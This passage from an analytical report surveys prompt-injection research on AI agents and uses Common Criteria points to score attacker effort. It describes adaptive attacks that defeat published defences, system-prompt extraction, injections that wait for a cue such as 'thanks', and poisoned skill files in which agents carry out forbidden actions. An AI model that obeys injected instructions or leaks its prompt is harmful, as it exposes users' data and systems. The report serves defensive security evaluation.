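Hofer and colleagues needed little hardware for their experiments, which ran on single GPUs. A black-box search for one pair of tasks took about 0.6 hours on average. Searching for a reusable injection took about 2.4 hours, compared with almost 22 hours for the gradient-based method.

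The choice of attacking model made a large difference:

| Target | Type of injection | GPT-5-mini as attacker | GPT-5 as attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | for one task | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | reusable | 10.7% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 | for one task | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5 | reusable | 0.4% | 4.7% |

Writing a reusable injection would count as expert work under the standards, but here most of the ability came from the model. An attacker can switch to a stronger model by changing one setting. People still had some work to do, because the attacking models sometimes refused to write injections. Hofer and colleagues changed their set-up to reduce refusals, which cut the share of empty or refused outputs from about 47% to 23% when GPT-5-mini was the attacker. Someone with no technical knowledge might have given up when the model refused.

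The gradient-based injections transferred poorly. Hofer and colleagues took injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models. The injections succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best result outside the Qwen family was 7.7%, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attacker therefore can't develop an injection on a free model and expect it to work on a commercial one. But this test didn't include injections from the black-box search, which are in ordinary language and may transfer better, as many of the human-written ones did in the contests.

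### Google's tests of its own assistant

Google attacks its own systems with the same kinds of program. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test in which an agent handles email for a user who has already mentioned private details, such as a passport number. The attacker controls one email. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the private details to the attacker when the user only asked for a summary. The same injection has to work in many conversations that the attacker hasn't seen.

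Google runs three automated attacks in this test. Two of them receive the probability that each attempt will succeed, so they can measure progress after every change. Outsiders don't normally get that information, so a success by either attack doesn't show what an outsider would need. The third attack adapts the black-box method that Hofer and colleagues used and works from the agent's replies alone. Google gives no success rates or costs in this account.

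Google still uses human testers alongside automation. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) lists four sources of new attacks: specialist human teams, automated testing, paid reports from outside researchers, and attacks that others have published. Automated testing covers more unusual cases than people could check by hand. Google then generates variants of each new attack and uses them to retrain its defences.

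### Attacks developed against published defences

An adaptive attack is developed against the particular defence or model it is tested on. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences, including detectors, warnings to the model and extra training, and bypassed all of them. Its gradient-based attacks succeeded more than half the time against every combination of agent and defence. One detector caught 61% of the original injections, but only 1% of the adapted ones on one agent and 10% on the other.

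The study used 100 test cases and two small open models, and it gave the attacker full access to both the agent and the defence. The results show that the defences could be broken, but they provide little evidence of how much skill an outsider would need to break them on a commercial product.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defences, two of them aimed mainly at jailbreaks. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. The team broke most of them more than 90% of the time, using gradient-based search, search using a language model, an attacking model trained by trial and error, and a contest with over 500 human participants. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work.

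They report how many attempts the language-model search needed on AgentDojo. This gives some idea of the effort, though they assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and didn't set out to measure how hard the defences were to break. The table shows the results for two of the four models.

| Defence | Success on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median attempts | Success on GPT-5 Mini | Median attempts |
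|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting (marks off parts of the input) | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
| Protect AI (detector) | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard (detector) | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor (detector) | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |

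The medians leave out cases where the search found no successful attack in 800 attempts, so they understate the effort needed against the stronger defences. Even so, the increases are small for a program that works unattended. PIGuard was the most effective defence on Gemini, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

The attack on the MELON defence is the clearest example of software doing an expert's work. On a Llama model, the search beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about how the defence worked. When Nasr and colleagues gave the attacking model that information, it soon found a way around the defence by itself, and the success rate rose to 95%. People still had to build the search and decide what information to give it.

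Later programs have done better still. *AutoDojo* (2026) compares its own automated attack with four earlier ones, giving each the same number of trials on the target:

| Defence | Best earlier attack | AutoDojo's attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1% | 52.4% |
| DataFilter | 5.7% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard | 18.1% | 28.0% |
| Progent | 5.1% | 7.7% |

An evaluator who had tested DataFilter with only the older programs might have wrongly concluded that breaking it required an expert, because the main requirement was a newer program. However, AutoDojo only tied with an earlier attack against one defence and did worse than an earlier attack against another.

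### How much still depends on skilled people

Nasr and colleagues found that people still outperformed the software. At least one human contestant succeeded in each of 29 scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of them. The search was allowed up to 800 attempts per scenario, and the best contestant needed as few as 50.

The gap is partly due to the counting method. The 100% combines the best results of a large group, usually fewer than 500 people per scenario, while the search had only one run at each. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. A fairer comparison would give the search several independent runs, since its results varied a lot. It is safer to conclude that the search was about as good as a strong contestant than that it was much worse than people.

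The advantage may since have moved towards software. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that human testing is close to its limit, because attacks from Gray Swan's contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. But testers reused old attacks on these newer models, so the results show only how well the models resist existing attacks. CAISI's test suggests that skilled people may still find new ones.

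Kurakin and colleagues then tried a swarm of AI agents, organised in teams that shared notes and their best results. The program also built a database of strategies that had worked, so later searches could start from them. At its strongest settings, the swarm could still fool the most robust models in the study, and every target became markedly easier to attack when the attacking agents were more capable. Two conditions made the test easier for the swarm. An attack only had to make the target take a harmless action unrelated to the user's request, and Google had switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini.

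Such a swarm belongs under equipment rather than multiple experts because its agents are software. The person who starts it may be only proficient, though its designer is an expert.

Attackers outside the laboratory don't seem to need software that writes attacks yet. OODA Loop's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* reports that Google's researchers found a growing number of malicious injections on public websites but judged them fairly unsophisticated. This finding describes current attackers, so it doesn't affect a rating of the effort an attack requires.

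### Whether layers make attackers spend more

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) says that the company's layers of protection make attacks on Gemini more difficult, expensive and complex. The layers include training the model to resist injections, as well as the measures Google described to Nassi and colleagues. Google argues that the layers force attackers to use methods that are easier to spot or need more resources, but it gives no figures for what attackers had to spend before or after the layers were added.

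The claim is plausible for people who write attacks by hand. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, MELON cut the share of successful submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode from 11.1% to 0.4%, or from about one in 9 to about one in 250. The same defence raised the search program's median on Gemini 2.5 Pro only from 13 attempts to 20.

These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the contest used a single pair of tasks for MELON and also required entrants to let the agent finish the user's own task. The contest rates were also erratic. With Spotlighting, the share of successful submissions rose on four of six models, probably more because of who took part than because of the defence. Still, there is good reason to expect people and programs to differ, because a defence that takes hundreds of tedious attempts to break mainly burdens an attacker who has to type them.

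The evidence doesn't suggest that attackers must switch to methods that are easier to spot. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections looked harmless, so detectors couldn't catch them without also blocking more legitimate text. Hofer and colleagues found something similar with GPT-5, where successful injections resembled the documents or instructions expected in the agent's task. Writing such text may require the attacker to know what the user is doing. That makes the attack harder, but it belongs under knowledge of the target.

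Fixed rules outside the model have a better record. Progent checks each tool call against a policy, so an injection that works on the model must still produce a call the policy allows. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, found that Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. A handwritten attack aimed at the defence did no better, at 2.6%. They describe this as a small test with one attack template on a weak model, and they didn't try a stronger, automatically optimised attack. AutoDojo's 7.7%, which does come from an automated attack, is also low.

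*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more than 20,000 attacks by an automated attacker on nine set-ups designed to keep secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in ordinary program code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. The result may not carry over to an agent's actions, because recognising a known secret is easier than judging whether the user wanted an email sent.

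Some designs go further and make the agent plan its steps before it reads any outside content. Nasr and colleagues didn't test these designs because the attacks would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. In those scenarios the attacker's skill doesn't matter, because there is no attack path to rate. But these designs suit only a limited range of tasks, because an agent often has to read outside content before it can decide what to do.

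### Levels for undefended and defended agents

The table applies the general Common Criteria points to these findings. They cover only expertise and equipment.

| Agent | Expertise | Equipment | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, on a model that follows known injections | layman | standard | 0 |
| Undefended, on a model that resists them | proficient with a ready-made program, otherwise expert | standard | 3 or 6 |
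| Defended by prompts, detectors or extra training | proficient with a ready-made program, otherwise expert | standard | 3 or 6 |
| Defended by fixed rules outside the model | expert, for now | standard, for now | 6 |

The first two rows differ because some models resist known injections without any added defence. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, a standard injection from AgentDojo worked 30% of the time on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and never on GPT-5 Mini. A layman with a copied injection therefore has a reasonable chance against Gemini 2.5 Pro but not against GPT-5 Mini. The search program succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75% of cases.

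The second and third rows have the same levels because the defences in the third row mostly increased the number of attempts needed, rather than requiring a different kind of skill. For both, the choice between 3 and 6 depends on whether a suitable program is available. An evaluator can check this by trying existing programs, and should record which program and attacking model they used, since a better program or model could lower the score without any change to the agent. The fourth row is less certain. Automated attacks have had little success there, but researchers have made far fewer attempts, and 6 points is a cautious estimate.

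None of these studies shows that an attacker needs multiple experts or bespoke equipment, and the case for specialised equipment is also weak. The defended assistant that Nassi and colleagues proposed scores 31 Common Criteria points, including 6 for an expert and 4 for a cluster of GPUs. The 6 points are reasonable because the proposal includes rules outside the model, but the experiments do not support the 4 for GPUs. Without those 4, the total is 27, which is still Beyond High. If someone then released a program that a proficient person could use against these defences, the total would drop to 24, and the assistant would fail at AVA_VAN.5. Of those 24 points, 21 would come from the assumed months of work and inside knowledge.

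## Knowledge of the target and window of opportunity

An attack on the defended Gemini assistant might still score 24 points, but 11 of those depend on the assumption that the attacker knows in detail how the defences work. If attackers can manage without that knowledge, the total drops to 13 and the assistant fails at AVA_VAN.3 and the two levels above it. The rating also gives no points for window of opportunity, on the assumption that attackers can send text to the assistant whenever they like. Both assumptions need checking for each agent.

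### What an attacker might need to know

For knowledge of the target, public information adds 0 points, restricted 3, sensitive 7 and critical 11. If an attack needs several pieces of information, Common Criteria counts only the most closely guarded one. The Joint Interpretation Library adds that anything a developer gives to every customer without special protection is public.

| Information | Who can get it | Likely points |
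|---|---|---|
| Victim's email address | colleagues, customers, often anyone | 0 (not about the product) |
| Agent's tools | any user of a commercial agent; staff and suppliers for an in-house one | 0 or 3 |
| System prompt | hidden from users, but often extractable | 0 unless extraction fails |
| Guardrails | anyone, if they are off the shelf; the developer's team, if custom-built | 0 to 11 |
| User's request | often guessable from where the agent will find the text | 0, or 3 for an internal routine |

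Personal details about the victim seem to help only a little. *AgentDojo* (2024), which introduced the test framework of the same name, reports that addressing the user and the model by their correct names raised the success rate by 1.9%, while wrong guesses weakened the attack significantly. An attacker who isn't sure of the names therefore loses little by leaving them out.

An injection's success can depend heavily on what the attacker asks for. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) tested injections on AgentDojo's simulated bank. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a request for personal data that didn't mention the password succeeded 93% of the time, while a request for the password alone never succeeded. An attacker can learn which requests work by experimenting with an ordinary account, which takes time and expertise but no inside knowledge.

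Anyone who uses a commercial agent can usually see its tools. In *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026), an attacking program had access to the task and the public tool interface, but not to the agent's private instructions, safety logic or model internals. It still found vulnerabilities in production agents.

### Secret system prompts

A system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, which users don't normally see. It can describe the agent's tools, its rules and any exceptions to them. According to *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026), some prompts also contain hidden defensive instructions or secret tokens for detecting injections, so a leaked prompt helps attackers target their injections more precisely.

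An injection that takes an expert a week to develop on an ordinary PC scores 7 Common Criteria points, so the agent fails at every AVA_VAN level. The developer could argue that the attack also requires the system prompt, which only a few named employees are allowed to read. Counting that knowledge raises the total to 18, and the agent passes at AVA_VAN.3. The extra points are unjustified if the attacker can easily extract the prompt or doesn't need it.

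*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that extracts a model's prompt by questioning it through an ordinary chat interface, favouring approaches that have already worked. The program made 20 attempts on each of 41 models and met its own criterion for success on every model. Closed commercial models took 4.8 turns of conversation on average. Telling the model not to reveal its prompt reduced the quality of the extracted text by only 6.0%, and describing the likely attacks to it reduced the quality by 18.4%.

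The result for the 41 models is weaker than it looks, because the test was whether different approaches produced similar answers, and a model could invent the same plausible instructions each time. About a quarter of the models also named the wrong developer. Zheng and colleagues had the true text for one part of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the extracted version matched it closely in meaning (0.94 on their similarity measure). But the true text came from decompiling software that Anthropic distributes, so an attacker could have read it without querying the agent.

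When testers know the secret in advance, they can tell a real leak from an invented answer. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, put a 16-character code in the system prompts of 363 models. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to get each model to reveal the code, and about eight in ten did. In 170 cases, the successful approach involved switching to another language, most often French.

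*Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) found that existing extraction methods do worse as prompts get longer and more structured, and when the attacker sees only part of the output. The prompts of large agents may therefore leak less completely than tests on short codes suggest, although an attacker may need only the few lines about tools and exceptions.

If twenty questions from an ordinary account reveal the useful parts of a secret prompt, the evaluator should score the work of asking them. That takes less than a day and no more skill than the expert already has, so the total goes back to 7. A developer should get points for a secret prompt only if evaluators have tried and failed to extract it and the attack doesn't work without it. Even then, the secret protects the agent only until the first attacker succeeds and shares it. The Joint Interpretation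 Library describes it as unusual for later attackers to need sensitive or critical information.

Serpa and colleagues advise developers to keep secrets out of system prompts altogether and to enforce important rules outside the model.

### Guardrails and the user's request

Many guardrails are detectors that anyone can download, so an attacker can practise against a copy. A custom guardrail is harder to study, but an attacker may not need to know how it works. Nasr and colleagues' search program usually beat MELON without information about how MELON worked. MELON resembles one of the five defences proposed for the Gemini assistant. Inside knowledge made the attack easier, but nobody has tested whether it becomes necessary when an assistant has all five defences, so the 11 points are a guess.

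Knowing the user's request can be more useful, because the attacker can then interfere with the task instead of replacing it. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tests this kind of attack with five models and 90 cases, each targeting a decision the agent must make to do what the user asked. The table compares these attacks with attacks that try to change the agent's objective, both against a defence that detects and removes injected text.

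| What the attack targets | Success with detection and removal |
|---|---|
| The agent's objective | 2.4% |
| What the agent observes | 9.5% |
| The state of the task | 12.1% |

A defence that restricts which tools the agent may use reduced the attack success rate only from 17.0% to 15.4%, because the attacks generally used the tools the task required and changed only the values the agent worked with.

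An attacker can often guess the user's request from where the agent will find the injected text. Someone who hides instructions in an invoice can assume that a user will ask the agent to check, file or pay it. This kind of guess should add no points to the rating. But an attack that depends on an internal routine, such as the order in which a company's agent checks invoices, requires knowledge of how the agent operates. If the company shares those details only with contractors under a non-disclosure agreement, 3 points seems fair.

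### Practice and delivery

The attacker needs access to an agent of the same kind to practise on, and a way to put the finished text where the victim's agent will read it. In *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), the attacker practises offline, learning from earlier attempts, and then gets a single try at each new case.

An attacker needs only a subscription to practise on a commercial agent. The provider can limit the number of requests or close suspicious accounts, but this barely changes the score if accounts are easy to get. Suppose the attacker needs 800 attempts, the most that Nasr and colleagues allowed their search program, and the provider closes each account after 100. The attacker would use up eight accounts. If each account counts as a sample of the product and the work takes less than a day, the window is "easy" and scores 1 point. Bans matter more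 when every account requires a verified identity or a business contract.

Delivery is usually just as simple. Anyone can send an email, publish a web page or share a document, and text on a public page may still be there months later. The Common Criteria level "unlimited" fits this kind of access better than "difficult", because it covers access that carries no risk of detection. Read literally, the criteria rate any attack that needs access for at least a month as "difficult", which scores 10 points, so a page that has to stay online for six weeks would seem to make the agent more secure. The six weeks should not count as elapsed time either, because that factor covers the effort the attacker has to keep up, and a web page needs none.

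The window of opportunity narrows if someone looks for planted text and removes it. If a company's mail filter deletes most injections within an hour, an attack will usually work only when the agent reads the message before then.

### Injections that wait for a cue

An injection can take effect long after the agent reads it. The calendar attack took effect when the user said thank you. Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) studied such delayed injections systematically in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*. Their attacker controls one piece of content that the agent retrieves, such as an email or a file, and sees neither the system prompt nor the user's messages. The injected text instructs the agent to take a harmful action once a certain condition is met.

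The experiment used 896 pairs of injections. The injections in each pair had the same goal and appeared in the same document, but one was a direct order and the other was an order to wait for a cue. In the first turn of each test, the user gave an AgentDojo agent an ordinary task that involved reading the document. In the second turn, the user said the cue. An attack counted as successful if the agent made the harmful tool call in either turn.

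| Model | Direct order | Waits for a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 0.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.1% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0% | 2.1% |
| Mean | 2.4% | 16.5% |

Direct orders never worked in the second turn, so the gap isn't due to an extra chance to obey. Szczepaniak and colleagues conclude that waiting helps most against models that reliably refuse direct orders. The two Qwen models don't fit that conclusion, because they refused every direct order and almost every conditional one. Most of the seven models are also well behind the current frontier.

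The team then tried 30 injections of each kind on nine commercial products, including Codex, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google Assistant. Conditional injections succeeded 43% to 83% of the time, and direct orders at most 3%. With so few trials, the true rate behind the 43% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 61%. Several of the products ran on small, cheap models, and the team tested only one plain type of direct order, so a better-written order might have narrowed the gap.

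Making an injected instruction wait for a cue changes the window of opportunity in two ways. First, the attacker can choose when the agent acts on it. The most effective cues were the words people use to end a conversation, when they're least likely to be watching. On Grok-4.20, these cues worked 59.6% of the time, compared with 19.3% for cues based on what the agent was asked to do. Second, the instruction can outlast a defence that acts only when the agent reads the document. A model trained to ignore instructions in outside content refused every direct instruction but carried out 11.8% of the conditional ones, always after the cue. According to the paper, the instruction was by then part of the conversation history, which the model trusts.

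On the other hand, the user now has to give the cue after the agent has read the text. With a word like "thanks" this hardly restricts the attack, so the window stays "unlimited". This requirement may matter more in long conversations, where the agent could lose the instruction or summarise it away, but the tests covered only two turns. Szczepaniak and colleagues also suggest, but didn't test, cues that would activate an injection only for a particular person, company or date. An attacker could then leave text on a public page for months without affecting most of the agents that read it, which would make the injection harder to notice.

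Better detection can narrow the window again. Retraining two existing detectors on conditional injections cut the attack success rate against a Llama agent from 34.3% to about 8%. However, the training and test injections came from the same generator, so attackers who word their conditions differently may do better.

### Skill files that the user installs

A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that prepares an agent for a kind of work, such as making presentations. Third parties write most skills, and users install them from online collections. The agent sees a short description of each installed skill at the start of every session and opens the full instructions when it decides they are relevant.

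*SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a skill contains a harmful instruction. In the basic version, the attacker adds text to the skill's main instructions. In stronger versions, the attacker can also add a script or add a sentence to the skill's description. The benchmark has 23 skills and 202 combinations of an injection with a user's task. In 76 of these, no agent should follow the injection under any circumstances, such as when it encrypts the user's files for ransom. In the other 126, whether the instruction is harmful depends on the circumstances. For example, uploading a backup to an outside server may be company policy or theft.

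The table shows how often some of the agents followed the plainly harmful instructions. The last column gives the share of injections that worked in at least one of five positions in the file. It uses a different set of injections from the middle column, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable.

| Model | Single attempt | At least one of five positions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 75.0% |
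| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 72.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 19.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.3% |

Agents followed the context-dependent instructions 41% to 79% of the time when they had no policy on the matter. Those figures are hard to interpret because an agent that makes an unrequested backup hasn't clearly done anything wrong. The results with an explicit prohibition are easier to interpret. Three models still carried out the forbidden action 26.1% of the time on average, and 43.7% when the attacker also controlled a sentence in the skill's description. Moving the harmful part into a script raised the success rate of context-dependent attacks from 53.8% to 71.8%, often because the agent ran the script without reading it.

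A poisoned skill gives the attacker a very wide window of opportunity. The agent reads the description in every session and the instructions whenever a relevant task comes up, until the user removes the skill. The attacker also needs to know very little about the user's request. Schmotz and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in attack success when they kept the injection in place and varied the task.

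The benchmark starts with the skill already installed, so it doesn't measure how hard it is to get the skill installed. An attacker who will accept any victim can publish a useful skill and wait, which scores 0 for window of opportunity. Reaching one particular company may take months of waiting or a break-in at the publisher of a skill the company already uses, and the evaluator should score either one as part of the attack path. A skill collection can also screen what it distributes. When Schmotz and colleagues used language models as screeners, the models approved 88% to 99% of clean skills and caught most of the injected ones.

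### User interaction

Some attacks work only if the victim does something, such as installing a skill, asking about the week or saying thank you. Nassi and colleagues score this user interaction, as does CVSS, but it isn't one of the five factors in the two standards. Common Criteria does allow other factors for particular types of product.

The window of opportunity factor measures the access an attacker must have. An injection can succeed only while someone is using the agent for a suitable task, but waiting for an everyday question requires nothing from the attacker, so ordinary use of the agent should score no points.

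A rare action can justify a window-of-opportunity score above 0. If a company uses its agent to compare supplier contracts once a year, an attacker who wants that company's data gets one chance a year and must have a contract among those being compared. A score of 4, for a moderate window, would be reasonable. For an attacker who doesn't care which company is the victim, the score should still be 0, because some company is comparing contracts on any given day.

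When an agent asks the user for approval, the attacker has all the access they need, and the outcome depends on whether the user notices that something is wrong. Points for access don't describe this well, so it makes more sense to treat the approval as a separate step in the attack path and measure how often people approve harmful actions.

Evaluators could instead add user interaction as a sixth factor, but they would also have to raise the thresholds. Otherwise nearly every indirect injection would gain points, and agents would get better ratings without being any harder to attack.

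### An open agent and a closed one

The table compares an agent that browses the public web for any subscriber with one that an insurer's staff use to summarise claims. The insurer's agent reads only internal records, which only employees with a login can create or change. For each agent, the table lists the points for knowledge of the target and window of opportunity, then adds the 7 points for an expert who works for a week with ordinary equipment.

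| Agent and route | Knowledge | Window | Total with the expert's week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing agent, through any web page | public, 0 | unlimited, 0 | 7, Basic |
| Claims agent, through text on a customer's claim form | restricted, 3 | easy, 1 | 11, Enhanced-Basic |
| Claims agent, through an employee who practises on the live system | restricted, 3 | moderate, 4 | 14, Moderate |
| Claims agent, with no route for an outsider's text | not needed | none | path ruled out |

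The customer can't buy a copy of the claims agent and has to practise on a similar model with invented records, so a week may not be enough. The employee can practise on the real agent, but every change to a record carries their name, and a hundred unusual entries would attract attention. Knowledge gets 3 points on the assumption that the insurer shares details of the agent with its contractors under a non-disclosure agreement.

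Restricting what an agent reads can improve its rating by one or two bands, more than most defences inside the model achieved. But it may also make the agent less likely to reject malicious instructions in what it reads. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (2025) tested versions of ChatGPT that people had customised for particular purposes. Role-play attacks by the user succeeded 30.8% of the time on average, indirect injection 92.2%, and poisoning the assistant's reference material 95.4%. The study attributes the difference to weaker defences against text that doesn't come from the user.

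The last row of the table needs the most evidence. Under Common Criteria, "none" doesn't apply to a networked product that attackers can reach remotely, so a login page isn't enough to justify that rating. The evaluator has to trace who wrote the text in the records. A login identifies the employee who saved a record, but if that employee pasted in a customer's letter, the customer wrote the text the agent will read, and the second row applies.

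## Attacks that succeed only some of the time

A points table rates the effort behind a successful attack, not how often the attack succeeds. The same injection may work in 60% of runs on one agent and 1% on another, yet both agents get the same score if it took equally long to write. An evaluator who treated the 1% as a failed attack would pass the second agent, even though the attacker could send the text again.

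### From one attempt to many

Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If every attempt has the same chance and none affects the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 100, all attempts fail with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

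| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99% | over 99% | 29 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 2,995 |

If an attack's success rate falls to a tenth of what it was, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts, which mainly burdens someone who types each one by hand.

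An attacker can aim the attempts at different people. If the attacker sends one text to 10,000 users and it works on 1% of their agents, about 100 users become victims. Even at 0.01%, the attacker gets one victim on average and has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

### When attempts aren't independent

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, but in tests of AI agents often neither is true. As an extreme example, suppose one agent in 100 always obeys a certain injection and the other 99 never do. The average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who sends the injection 100 times to one randomly chosen agent still has only a 1% chance of success.

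A milder version of this appears in the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's July 2026 report on the model and its test results. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer through its screen, and 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All 15 successes came from one scenario, where the success rate was 7.5%. If every attempt had independently had a 0.54% chance of success, the attacker should have succeeded at least once in about nine of the 14 scenarios.

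When success rates differ between scenarios, putting the average rate into the formula overstates the share of scenarios that an attacker will eventually break. The error can be large. In an older result reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula gives 38% for ten attempts, which is close, but 99% for 100.

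The error can also go the other way. An attacker who rewrites the text after each failure may have a better chance on the next attempt, as the search programs did. Resending unchanged text doesn't bring this advantage, although plain repetition also helped in CAISI's test. Defenders can also adapt, for instance by blocking a sender after three suspicious emails, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed.

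When the same text is sent to many users, the average number of victims doesn't depend on whether the results are independent, but the spread does. Suppose all 10,000 agents use the same filter, which has a 1% chance of missing a new injection that always works if it gets through. The average is still 100 victims, but there is a 99% chance of no victims and a 1% chance of 10,000. A company that could cope with 100 compromised accounts might not survive 10,000.

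### Developers' figures from 2026

The most detailed recent figures for repeated attempts come from Anthropic, which reports results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from attacks in its public contests. The attacks are designed to make agents leak private data, destroy files, take over systems or send money while coding, using tools or operating a computer through its screen. Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several models, so the benchmark tests resistance to effective existing attacks rather than new ones written for the model being tested.

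The table combines results from July with those in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September. The last column applies the formula to the success rate for one attempt.

| Model | Card | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September | 0.4% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
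| Claude Fable 5 | September | 0.6% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |

The July card also gives 15-attempt rates of 20.8% for GPT-5.5, 30.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In September, the most robust model from another developer was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%.

The lowest rates depend on very few successful attacks. Fable 5.1's figures come from five successes in 7,124 runs, a rate of 0.07%. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02% to 0.16%, even if every run were independent.

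The GPT figures come from Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI. OpenAI's own system card for GPT-5.5 has one injection test, according to a comparison by VentureBeat. The test covers connectors, which link the model to outside services, and uses known attacks. The card gives a single score without results for repeated attempts, so it can't be used to check Anthropic's figures.

Anthropic has since released newer Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test included. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the smaller Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against adaptive attackers but did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. Most of its remaining weakness on that benchmark was in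 operating a computer screen.

### The same models against a trained attacker

Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves through search and training, with some help from people. Gray Swan trains it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it against newer models in the same scenarios, making 200 attempts per scenario. In September, Anthropic reported results for this attacker and a stronger version trained longer on more varied attacks.

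The table covers models that reason at length before they act. The probes in the last column are programs that flag anything in a tool's output that looks like an injected instruction.

| Model | Earlier attacker: attempts | Earlier attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker: attempts | Stronger attacker: scenarios | Stronger attacker, with probes: attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 | 12.80% |
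| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 86.87% | 40 of 40 | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 | 15.76% |

The probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 by more than three quarters. But with 200 attempts, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios, only two fewer than without probes. How good a defence the probes are therefore depends on how many attempts a real attacker would get.

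Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test, because real attackers don't know the exact situation in advance and repeated attempts make them easier to detect. That is a fair reason not to expect the same success rates in ordinary use, but it is weaker where many companies use a coding agent in much the same way, because an attacker can then build similar scenarios to practise on.

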